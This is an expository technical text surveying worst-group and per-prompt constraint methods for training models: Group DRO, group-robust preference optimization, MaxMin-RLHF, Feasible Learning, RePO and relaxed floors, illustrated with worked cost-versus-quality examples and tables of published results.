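The best-known algorithm for the worst-group objective is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version of it for training neural networks. It works with losses, which measure error, so the worst group is the one with the highest average loss. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every training step has three parts:

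1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After ten examples from each, the worse-served group has 69% of the weight, and after 50 it has 98%. In real training, its loss would fall as its weight grew, which would slow the shift. An earlier algorithm prioritized, at each step, the group with the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

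They tested it on three classification tasks in which a clue usually gives the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, the model tells waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it predicts hair colour, and fewer than 1% of the training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" often but not always indicate a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in percent, first on average and then for the worst group.

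| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sampling every group equally often did nearly as well on the photographs but made the worst group slightly worse on MultiNLI. Equal sampling amounts to using fixed group weights, which can fail when the problem isn't convex, just as a fixed weight on quality can. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a loss of 1.0.

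These gains depended on preventing the model from memorizing its training data, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. Without that, Group DRO classified every CelebA training photograph correctly but got only 41.1% right on new photographs from the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, there is no worst group for the algorithm to prioritize. Memorization reduces accuracy most in small groups, so the researchers also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

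A designer who wants every group to meet a floor b has to change Group DRO, because its weights always add up to 1 and so it favours some group even when all of them are served well. The designer can instead give each group a separate multiplier that rises while the group is below b and falls towards zero while it is above, so the pressure to improve any group disappears once all of them meet the floor.

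### Groups with different preferences

Language models learn largely from comparisons between responses, and different groups may prefer different ones. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt Group DRO to this kind of data. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. If people preferred response y_w to response y_l, the loss on that pair is:

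−log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected response, with both changes measured relative to the reference policy. Group-robust preference optimization minimizes the highest average loss of any group, using the same gradual reweighting as Group DRO. It also adds a description of the group to each prompt, so the policy can answer different groups differently. Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate the method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm with the same initials.

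Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred response was a country's most common answer, and the rejected one was a random other answer. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss. For the worst-performing country, the robust version had a lower loss and ranked more pairs correctly than the ordinary version. The gap between countries also narrowed. They present these results as graphs. Because the task was to predict national opinions, the results are only indirect evidence about helpfulness.

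The method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, giving more weight to examples from the smaller group worked almost as well. In some others, the robust version with the squared loss overfitted and chose worse responses than the ordinary version.

A high loss can also reflect disagreement within a group. If its members split evenly between two responses, the average loss can't fall below 0.69, but if 90% prefer the same one, it can fall to 0.33. An algorithm that prioritises the group with the highest loss would keep favouring the divided group after the model had learned all it could about it.

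In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer the groups from users' choices, so they don't need to know them in advance. They start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. They then retrain each model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeat both steps until the assignments stabilize. In each round of policy training, they compute the policy's average reward for every group and update the policy to increase the reward of the group with the lowest average. This step requires the reward models to share a scale, because a constant added to one model's scores could change which group appears to be worst off.

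In their main experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of users from each group predicted one group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the other's with 70.4%. With ten majority users for every minority user, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The average weighted by number of users was 68.9%, slightly above the 68.6% for the balanced data, so an operator who looked only at the average would not have noticed the problem.

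The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, in several ways on three such pairs of preferences. The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, first for the majority and then for the minority. At a ratio of 1:1, the two groups are equal in size.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
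| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Averaged over the two groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 55 to 59% of comparisons. A single reward model won about 54% with balanced (1:1) data and 50% with 10:1 data. The 10:1 comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because its reward models seem to have been trained on equal numbers of each kind of user. Compared with the 1:1 model, the minority gained 8, 2 and 3 points, but with only 50 test prompts, differences of that size could be chance. *MPO* (2025), a framework for combining different preferences in a post-processing step, cites practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF as one of its motivations.

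A more recent test found little benefit from group-robust preference optimization. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 pairs of answers about European financial regulation. Three AI judges scored its answers to 100 new questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The robust method raised the overall score by 0.09 and ordinary DPO by 0.11. That gap is too small to show that the robust method does worse on average, and overall scores can't show whether the worst-served group gained.

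### How the choice of groups decides who is protected

In the earlier example, the floor helped speakers of language B because the hard prompts were concentrated among them. Suppose instead that 10% of the prompts in each language are hard. Answering every prompt briefly then gives both languages an average of 0.83, so a floor of 0.82 for each language protects no hard prompts. Raising the floor to 0.86 doesn't protect them either, because the policy then improves only easy prompts, as it does under an average floor.

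If the operator groups prompts by difficulty and sets a floor of 0.75 for the hard group, eleven twelfths of hard prompts get thorough answers, the same share as under a CVaR floor of 0.75 on the worst 10%. A group floor therefore protects people only if the operator groups prompts by something related to answer quality. Language and country are easy to record but may have little to do with quality. Difficulty is strongly related to it, but the operator has to recognize hard prompts before seeing how the model does on them.

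Groups can also overlap, and a floor on each of two groups doesn't protect the people who belong to both. Suppose users divide into four equally large sets by education and fluency in English:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| More educated | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Less educated | 0.94 | 0.70 |

If less educated users and non-native speakers each average 0.82, both groups meet a floor of 0.82, even if people who belong to both get only 0.70. This pattern is realistic, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped most for users described as both less educated and non-native.

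The operator can treat each combination as a group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Sagawa and colleagues tried a moderate version of this with CelebA. They replaced the characteristic that mattered, whether the person was male, with a related one, whether the person wore lipstick. They also added four irrelevant characteristics, which made 64 groups. Accuracy for the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Imperfect groups can therefore still give substantial protection if they are related to the real source of the problem.

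Dividing prompts into finer groups leaves less data for each group. If the operator scores a random 50 prompts from a group whose true average is 0.83, with one hard prompt in ten, the measured average will be below 0.80 about one time in eight. With 64 such groups, about eight would appear to be below 0.80 although all are served equally well. A worst-group objective would then shift effort towards groups whose samples happened to include more hard prompts, and a floor of 0.80 would raise false alarms. Merging small groups makes the averages more reliable but lets more good answers offset bad ones.

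### When badly served users leave

Operators often don't know which groups their users belong to, because they don't ask or because they don't know which characteristics matter. A constraint on CVaR is one way to protect the worst cases without such labels. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a further difficulty, which is that badly served users may leave. In their model, the number of users in each group changes from one period to the next as follows:

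next period's users = current users × share who stay + new users

The share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

Suppose 900 majority users get answers of quality 0.90 and 100 minority users get answers of quality 0.50. Suppose also that the share of each group that stays each month equals the quality it receives, and that 90 new majority users and 10 new minority users arrive each month. The majority remains at 900, while the minority shrinks to 60 after one month, then to 40 and 30, and eventually settles at 20. Average quality rises from 0.86 to 0.89, although nobody's answers have improved. An operator required to keep average quality at or above 0.86 could now make the answers worse to save money and still meet the requirement.

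If the operator also retrains the model on data from its current users, the minority's share of that data falls from 10% to about 2%. Training for the average then gives less weight to the people who remain, so their answers get worse and more of them leave. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even if two groups start out equal in size and accuracy. In one simulation, small random differences gave one group slightly less data, and retraining enlarged the gap. After 500 rounds, that group had almost disappeared.

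A worst-group floor interrupts the process. If minority users in the example got answers of quality 0.80, their number would settle at 50 instead of 20. But a floor needs group labels, so Hashimoto and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't. They minimize the highest average loss over every distribution of cases that is close enough to the observed one:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ (1/a − 1)²

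P is the observed distribution of cases, Q is a reweighted version of it, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. The share of the smallest group that the designer wants to protect is a. The limit on D allows Q to consist entirely of any one group with at least that share, so no such group can have an average loss above the quantity that training minimizes.

In practice, the designer chooses a cut-off for the loss and minimizes the average squared amount by which cases exceed it. Cases below the cut-off don't count, and a case twice as far above it as another counts four times as much. In the simulation with two equal groups, this method kept minority accuracy at about 80%.

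The researchers also tested the robust objective on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They trained the system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions. Online workers copied tweets in one of the dialects, rated the system from 1 to 5 and reported whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. With the robust objective, the minority's median satisfaction was 4.0 instead of 3.7, and 85% of minority users stayed instead of 70%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the majority.

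This is evidence that worse service can drive people away, but the departures were simulated. The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they copied, and people who say they would stop using a product may not do so. Users of a real service may also stay because they have no good alternative, in which case the average would reflect more of the poor service.

The robust objective can also protect the wrong cases, because it emphasizes high losses whatever their cause, including mislabelled data, deliberate sabotage or prompts that no model could answer. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, because the cases it emphasizes may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

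### Levelling down

Another way to protect a badly served group is to require equal quality for all groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that designers can meet this requirement by making the better-served groups worse off, which they call levelling down. For example, a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers in women than in men could meet it by missing as many in men, but no woman would benefit. They compare this with what Jackson, Mississippi did when it was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools, which was to close them.

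The problem is worse when the aim is to cut costs, because lower quality usually saves money. Suppose again that the policy may return empty answers at no cost. If equality between groups is the only requirement, the cheapest policy gives everyone an empty answer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody, not to every loss for a better-served group. Their objection doesn't apply if the operator moves some of a fixed amount of computing time from language A to language B, because the change that makes A's answers worse also improves B's. They accept that even losses that help nobody may sometimes be justified, for instance as temporary pressure. A county in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the best-served users until it works acceptably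 for the others.

As a remedy, they propose replacing equality with a minimum for each group, called a worst-group floor. They demonstrate it on a standard dataset, where a classifier gave positive decisions to men much more often than to women. Enforcing equal rates lowered the rate for men. When they instead required a minimum rate for each group, the rate for women rose to match the rate for men, which didn't fall. For the same degree of equality, the minimum usually reduced overall accuracy more than enforcing equal rates did. These results are for the training data.

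Their reply works well for a classifier trained for accuracy, because lowering the rate for men does nothing to help meet the minimum. It works less well for an operator minimizing cost, who can save by reducing quality wherever it is above the floor. In the first example in this section, a floor of 0.82 left language A at 0.86. If empty answers are allowed, the cheapest policy levels A down to 0.82 as well, by giving an empty answer to every hard prompt in A and to a few easy ones, which saves only 0.08 per prompt.

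An operator can close this gap by setting each group's floor at the common minimum or the group's present quality, whichever is higher. In the example, language A would stay at 0.86 while B rose to 0.82, for a total cost of 2.78. This rule also preserves any advantage a group already has, so it is easier to defend when serving one group well doesn't make service worse for another.

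## Training with a floor on every prompt

A floor on every prompt prevents good answers to some prompts from offsetting bad answers to others. In the worked example, suppose the floor is 0.75 and each prompt always gets the same kind of answer. Then only the hard prompts need thorough answers, so the cost per prompt is 5.0 and the average quality is 0.89.

The lowest cost of meeting an average helpfulness floor of 0.89 is 4.7. This solution gives thorough answers to every easy prompt and a quarter of the hard ones, and leaves the other hard prompts at 0.20. The per-prompt floor raises every hard prompt to 0.80 with the same average, at a 6% higher cost.

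### One multiplier for each prompt

An average floor has one multiplier for all traffic. A per-prompt floor has a multiplier λ(x) for each prompt x, and the quantity to minimize becomes:

E[c(x, y) + λ(x)(b − q(x, y))]

Each prompt gets the response that maximizes λ(x)q(x, y) − c(x, y), the same rule as before except that the multiplier on quality now depends on the prompt. In the example, the multiplier for easy prompts is zero because their responses exceed the floor without increasing c. Hard prompts need a multiplier of at least 40/0.60 ≈ 67.

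The shared multiplier is also about 67 under the average floor of 0.89. Raising quality on easy prompts takes only 60 per unit, which is less than the multiplier, so the policy upgrades all of them. These upgrades account for 2.7 of the 3.7 that the policy uses beyond what short answers require.

Training can find the separate multipliers by updating each one whenever its prompt comes up:

λ(x) ← max(0, λ(x) + η(b − Q(x)))

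A prompt's multiplier rises while its answers are below the floor and falls while they are above it. Suppose the step size η is 10 and short answers to a hard prompt are 0.55 below the floor. The multiplier then rises by 5.5 per visit and passes 67 on the 13th visit. The policy then switches to thorough answers, which are 0.05 above the floor, and the multiplier falls by 0.5 per visit until the policy switches back. The policy settles into a cycle of eleven thorough answers and one short one. Average helpfulness over the cycle is exactly at the floor of 0.75, but users get whichever kind of answer the policy was giving when training stopped.

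### Feasible Learning

Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, propose a method with constraints and no objective. It looks for any model whose loss on every training example is at or below a limit ε. A limit on loss acts as a floor on quality. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the model's loss on each example in a small batch.
2. Raise the multiplier of each example whose loss is above ε, in proportion to the excess, and lower the multipliers of the others, but never below zero.
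3. Adjust the model to reduce the losses, weighting each example by its multiplier.

When the model handles an example well, that example's multiplier soon falls to zero and the example stops influencing training. The extra work is one small update per example, so training takes about as much compute as usual. A designer who also wants to reduce serving cost can add it to the quantity that the third part minimizes.

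Ramirez and colleagues tried this on language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), setting one constraint for each pair of responses, or 12,859 constraints for Llama 3.1 8B. Each constraint limits the loss on its pair, which sets a minimum for the probability that the model assigns to the preferred response being better. They used a relaxed version of the method, which allows violations but penalizes them. The table gives losses on test pairs.

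| Model | Average, ordinary DPO | Average, with constraints | Highest, ordinary DPO | Highest, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.424 | 3.40 | 2.69 |
| Zephyr 3B | 0.402 | 0.457 | 7.42 | 5.35 |

The constraints lowered the highest loss and slightly raised the average loss. On Llama's worst pair, the probability of preferring the right response rose from 3.4% to 6.8%, so the model still strongly favoured the wrong one. The highest loss is a noisy measure because it depends on a single pair, but the average loss among the worst pairs also fell.

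On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to classify, strict constraints did not help. Accuracy on new photographs was 93% with or without them, and the highest loss was 15.5 with them and 12.8 without. The model could fit nearly all 50,000 training photographs either way, so there were few poorly fitted examples for the constraints to improve.

### Adding a quadratic charge

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, also give each training example its own multiplier, but they keep an objective and change how the method charges for violations. Neural networks make the problem non-convex, so the best multipliers may not lead to the best policy. The cycle in the worked example is a simple case of this. Their remedy is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a charge that grows with the square of the shortfall. If s = b − Q(x) is the shortfall on a prompt, the total charge is:

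α · max(0, s + λ/2α)² − λ²/4α

While the prompt is below its floor, this penalty equals λs + αs², the usual linear term plus a quadratic one. Far above the floor, the penalty is constant, so extra quality does not reduce it.

With α = 140 in the worked example, a short answer to a hard prompt incurs a penalty of 140 × 0.55² ≈ 42 even when its multiplier is zero. This is more than the 40 lost by giving a thorough answer instead, so the policy gives thorough answers and does not switch back. Any α above about 132 ends the cycle.

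In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, updates their multipliers and updates the model once. A single pass through the model gives both the objective and the constraint violations, so the method adds almost no time. On one task, a pass through the data took 910 seconds, compared with 939 seconds for an average constraint.

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

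- **Re-ranking.** ModernBERT, a small model that scores text instead of generating it, ranks ten passages for a search query. The objective favours short passages, which cost a language model less to read. For every query, the relevant passage must outscore each of the other nine by a set margin.
- **Tool calling.** Two models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and xLAM-2, decide whether to call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that they can't help or answer directly. The objective keeps the model close to a reference model trained to use tools. For every example, the right choice must have at least a set probability, and each wrong choice at most a set probability.
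- **Safety.** A 7-billion-parameter Llama model must be likely to refuse every unsafe prompt and unlikely to refuse any safe one. The objective keeps it close to a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions.

Of the tasks, re-ranking is closest to reducing cost while keeping quality above a floor. On each task, the researchers compared four formulations: a penalty with one weight fixed in advance, an average constraint with one adjustable multiplier, a constraint on every example, and a relaxed version of that per-example constraint. The table compares the first three on test data. "Worst 5%" is the mean violation among the worst 5% of cases, a form of CVaR, and lower is better in every column.

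| Formulation | Re-ranking, worst 5% | Re-ranking, objective | Tool calling, worst 5% | Tool calling, objective | Safety, worst 5% | Safety, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 33 | 16 | 8.2 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Average constraint | 120 | 42 | 18 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Constraint on every example | 2.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Constraining every example reduced the worst violations on all three tasks. Hounie and colleagues write that it also gave a better objective than the average constraint on all three, but in their table the average constraint did slightly better on tool calling, at 7 compared with 7.5. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

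It is surprising that the stricter constraint gave a better objective, because at the same required level the best policy under the looser average constraint must do at least as well. The researchers' explanation is that a shared multiplier puts too much pressure on examples that don't need it. The required levels also differed, at least in re-ranking, where the average constraints in the full results had margins of 50 to 100 and the per-query constraints had margins of 1 or 3.

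### What the violations mean in practice

The re-ranking gap between 2.4 and 120 overstates the practical difference because the scores have no fixed scale. In the full results, one heavily relaxed model had a worst-5% violation of 2.4 and ranked the relevant passage in the top three for 59% of queries. A model with an average constraint had a worst-5% violation of 112 but ranked the relevant passage in the top three for 62%.

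Two models' rankings can be compared more fairly when the passages they select are about equally long. With a margin of 1 on every query, the top three passages averaged 62 tokens and included the relevant one for 88% of queries. With the strictest average constraint, they averaged 64 tokens and included it for 81%. With training only for relevance, they averaged 74 tokens and included it for 91%. With a margin of 3 on every query, they averaged 67 tokens, about 9% fewer than with relevance-only training, and included it for 90%.

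In re-ranking, making the average constraint stricter instead of setting a floor for every prompt did not help the worst cases. As the required average margin rose from 50 to 100, the worst-5% violation went from 112 to 145, with no downward trend in between. Over the same range, the mean surplus above the requirement grew from 59 to 155. The model could meet a stricter average by widening the relevant passage's lead on easy queries.

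Hounie and colleagues say that raising a fixed penalty doesn't reduce large violations either, but their full results include an exception, in which increasing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 cut the worst-5% violation from 224 to 21. The increase also raised the length objective from 2.4 to 81, which eliminated most of the saving.

On tool calling, constraining every example evened out the results. The table gives the smaller Llama model's F1 scores, which measure how reliably it recognizes each situation. A perfect score is 100.

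| Formulation | Tool call | Follow-up question | Unable to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average constraint | 77 | 60 | 87 |
| Constraint on every example | 79 | 77 | 79 |

The average constraint let good performance on requests the model couldn't fulfil offset poor performance on requests that needed a follow-up question. The score of 60 varied by 12 points between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With xLAM-2, follow-up scores rose from 76 to 81, and the other two scores barely changed.

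The model trained with the strictest average constraint refused 100% of unsafe prompts, and the model trained with a constraint on every prompt refused 99.8%. When GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's, the average-constrained model won 41.2% of comparisons and the other won 45.0%. Hounie and colleagues attribute the average-constrained model's lower win rate to its having moved further from the original. Their evidence is inconsistent, because one table gives distances of 5 for the average-constrained model and 0.2 for the other, while another table gives 0.17 and 0.15.

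All of these experiments constrain the probabilities of given responses or ranking margins, which the training program can calculate exactly, rather than judged helpfulness. A floor on helpfulness would require the model to write several responses to each prompt and a reward model to score them. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed examples. On some other data, improvements on the training examples did not carry over to new ones.

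Reinforcement learning on a large set of prompts would raise another difficulty, because training updates a multiplier only when its prompt comes up. The runs here went through their data ten times, so each multiplier had about ten updates. If training uses each prompt only once or twice, its multiplier has little chance to adjust. The quadratic penalty partly makes up for this because it applies from the first time a prompt is used. In re-ranking with a very small step size, removing the quadratic penalty lowered the relevance score from at least 0.72 to 0.49, where 1 means the relevant passage always comes first.

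### Counting only the violations

Peng and colleagues designed rectified policy optimization (RePO) for harmful outputs. It uses one shared weight instead of a multiplier for each prompt. Here C(x, y) is a harm score, and a response is safe if its score is zero or less. To prevent "safety compensation", in which very safe responses make up for unsafe ones, RePO replaces each score with max(C, 0) before averaging. In their example of two responses with scores of −10 and 5, this changes the average from −2.5 to 2.5. The new average can fall to zero only if both responses are safe.

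Each round of training has four parts:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and two reward models score each response for helpfulness and harm.
2. For safe responses, the update aims only to increase helpfulness.
3. For unsafe responses, it aims to increase helpfulness minus λ times harm, divided by 1 + λ to keep the scale comparable.
4. The weight λ rises in proportion to the batch average of max(C, 0), up to a cap. It never falls.

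The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, which constrains the average.

| Model | Training | Average harm | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
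| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models are far below the harm limit of zero on average, but 9% and 23% of their responses are unsafe. RePO reduced those shares to 4% and 9%. It also reduced average harm, especially on Llama, so some of the improvement may come from stronger pressure towards safety overall. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated 72% of RePO's responses safe for Alpaca, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF, and 69% compared with 46% for Llama.

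To apply the same idea to helpfulness, a designer can replace the harm score with the shortfall b − q(x, y) and minimize:

E[c(x, y)] + λ · E[max(b − q(x, y), 0)]

In the worked example, short answers to easy prompts have no shortfall, so the policy never upgrades them, however large λ is. Short answers to hard prompts have a shortfall of 0.55, so the policy upgrades them once λ exceeds 40/0.55 ≈ 73. A single λ can therefore work for every prompt if it is high enough for the prompt that needs the highest value. Capping λ below 73 would leave all the hard prompts at 0.20.

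RePO rectifies the score of each response, which doesn't work well when answers are simply right or wrong. With scores of 1 or 0 and a floor of 0.9, every wrong answer has a shortfall of 0.9 and every right answer has none, so the average shortfall is 0.9 times the overall error rate. Reducing it is the same as raising average accuracy, and for any given λ the policy can again neglect hard prompts. The designer has to rectify each prompt's average score instead, using max(b − Q(x), 0). A prompt that the model gets right 95% of the time then adds nothing to the penalty, while one that it gets right 20% of the time adds 0.7. Estimating Q(x) requires several responses to each prompt.

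If a penalty averages harm scores over prompts before taking the maximum with zero, a low score on one prompt can still offset a high score on another. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes its penalty this way, from the model's expected harm. For two prompts with scores of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0.

In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "rectified" for a check on average accuracy. At each step, they compare the model's accuracy on a batch of prompts with the original model's. If the model's accuracy is too low, they train it for accuracy, and otherwise for shorter reasoning. Among problems on which the reasoning became shorter, accuracy fell on 12.5% and rose on 31% in SAT Math, and fell on 20% and rose on 24% in GSM8K. Some changes in both directions are probably noise. Two other shortening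 methods lowered accuracy on 27 to 38% of such problems, so an average check can still be better than none.

### When a floor can't be met

Some prompts can't reach their floor whatever the model does. Suppose again that 5% of prompts in the worked example score 0.10 with any answer. They are 0.65 below the floor, so with a step size of 10, their multipliers rise by 6.5 on every visit. After 100 visits, these multipliers reach 650, compared with about 67 for hard prompts.

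This would do little harm if the policy could choose its answer to each prompt independently, because it would give each impossible prompt the answer with the lowest loss. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, and training weights each prompt by its multiplier. After 100 visits, the impossible prompts make up 5% of traffic but have 83% of the total weight. Training then improves answers to the hard prompts more slowly, or makes them worse in exchange for tiny gains on other prompts.

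Serving costs can also rise. If a thorough answer to one of these prompts costs an extra 40 and raises quality from 0.10 to 0.11, it becomes worthwhile once the multiplier passes 4,000, after about 620 visits. The policy would then spend an average of 2.0 more per prompt for almost no improvement.

Mislabelled prompts have the same effect. If the reference answer to a sum is wrong, every correct response is scored as a failure, so the multiplier keeps rising and training pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer.

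Ramirez and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a model to predict people's ages from 4,438 photographs. They set the permitted error to zero, although some photographs appeared twice with different ages. The strict method had a mean squared error of 0.47 on new photographs, compared with 0.42 for ordinary training. The researchers attribute the higher error to the growing multipliers. In another set of runs, the strict method did better, at 0.41 compared with 0.45, so the harm wasn't consistent.

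The multipliers can also help developers find problems in their data. The photographs with the 20 largest multipliers included a blurred one, one of an unusually old person and one of a subject who appeared more than once with conflicting labels. The model had eventually fitted these photographs closely, so developers would not have found them by looking at the final losses.

RePO limits the damage by capping its weight λ, although a few impossible prompts are enough to drive the weight up to the cap.

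### Relaxing the floor

Another remedy is to let each prompt fall short by an amount u(x), called a relaxation, and charge the objective for it. With a quadratic charge, the problem becomes:

minimize E[c(x, y)] + β · E[u(x)²], subject to Q(x) ≥ b − u(x) and u(x) ≥ 0 for every prompt x

The parameter β sets how expensive a shortfall is. For a single prompt with multiplier λ, the terms that involve the relaxation or the floor are:

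βu² + λ(b − Q − u)

The best u balances the two effects of increasing it. The charge βu² rises at a rate of 2βu, and the second term falls at a rate of λ, so u = λ/2β. Substituting this gives:

λ(b − Q) − λ²/4β

This is the usual penalty minus a term that grows with the square of the multiplier. The expression is largest at λ = 2β · max(b − Q, 0), so the multiplier no longer grows without limit. If a prompt can't meet its floor and stays 0.65 below it, the multiplier settles at 1.3β. During training, the extra term makes each multiplier decay in proportion to its size, so old violations gradually lose influence.

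Substituting the best λ into the expression gives β · max(b − Q, 0)². A relaxed floor is therefore equivalent to penalizing each prompt in proportion to the square of its shortfall. One prompt that is 0.5 below the floor adds the same penalty as 25 prompts that are 0.1 below. Hounie and colleagues prefer this to a chance constraint because it limits the size of violations as well as their number.

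Suppose the policy in the worked example can mix short and thorough answers to the same prompt. Raising quality on a hard prompt by one unit worsens the rest of the objective by about 67, so the best shortfall is 67/(2β), or about 33/β. The table shows the result for a floor of 0.75. The last column gives the multiplier for an impossible prompt, if the traffic contains any.

| β | Quality of hard prompts | Cost per prompt | Multiplier of an impossible prompt |
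|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | 0.20 | 1.00 | up to 78 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 2.44 | 130 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 1,300 |
| No relaxation | 0.75 | 4.67 | no limit |

A small β saves money and limits the influence of impossible prompts, but it leaves hard prompts further below their floor. The optimal shortfall is proportional to the cost of quality, so prompts that are twice as expensive to improve may fall twice as far short. A relaxed floor thus brings back some of the average floor's bias against expensive prompts. But surpluses on easy prompts don't offset shortfalls elsewhere, as they do under the average floor, and each further drop in a prompt's quality adds a larger penalty than the last.

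The safety experiment shows the same trade-off. As β fell from 20 to 10 to 5, the model refused fewer unsafe prompts (73%, 49%, then 21%), while its win rate on ordinary instructions rose from 46.8% to 48.4% to 49.9%. At these weaker settings, the relaxed method had no clear advantage over an average constraint, which in one run gave a 40% refusal rate and a 49.6% win rate.

Feasible Learning has no other objective to trade off against the shortfalls, so the size of the penalty on them doesn't change which model is best, though it still affects training. On the age task, test error ranged from 0.37 to 0.44 across five penalty settings, and the lowest penalties gave the best results. Ramirez and colleagues found that choosing a good setting could take extensive tuning, which reduces one advantage of stating a floor directly.

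A designer can avoid impossible floors by setting each prompt's floor at b or at the quality an existing model achieves on it, whichever is lower. The existing model meets all these floors, so the problem always has a solution. Wu and colleagues use the original model as a reference for the same reason, though only for average accuracy. However, this rule protects only the quality users already have. If the existing model gives short answers to hard prompts, the floor for those prompts is 0.20, which doesn't require the policy to improve on those answers.

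## Why quality on a single prompt is hard to measure

To enforce a floor on every prompt, an operator has to estimate Q(x), the model's quality on each prompt x, with a reward model or a judge (a language model that grades responses). These estimates contain errors. Under an average floor, overestimates on some prompts can cancel underestimates on others, but a per-prompt floor applies to each estimate separately, so the errors don't cancel.

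Suppose 10,000 prompts all have a true quality of 0.80, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimated average will typically be off by about 0.001. But if each prompt must score at least 0.75, about 31% of them will appear to fail. If their true quality were 0.70, about 31% would appear to pass.

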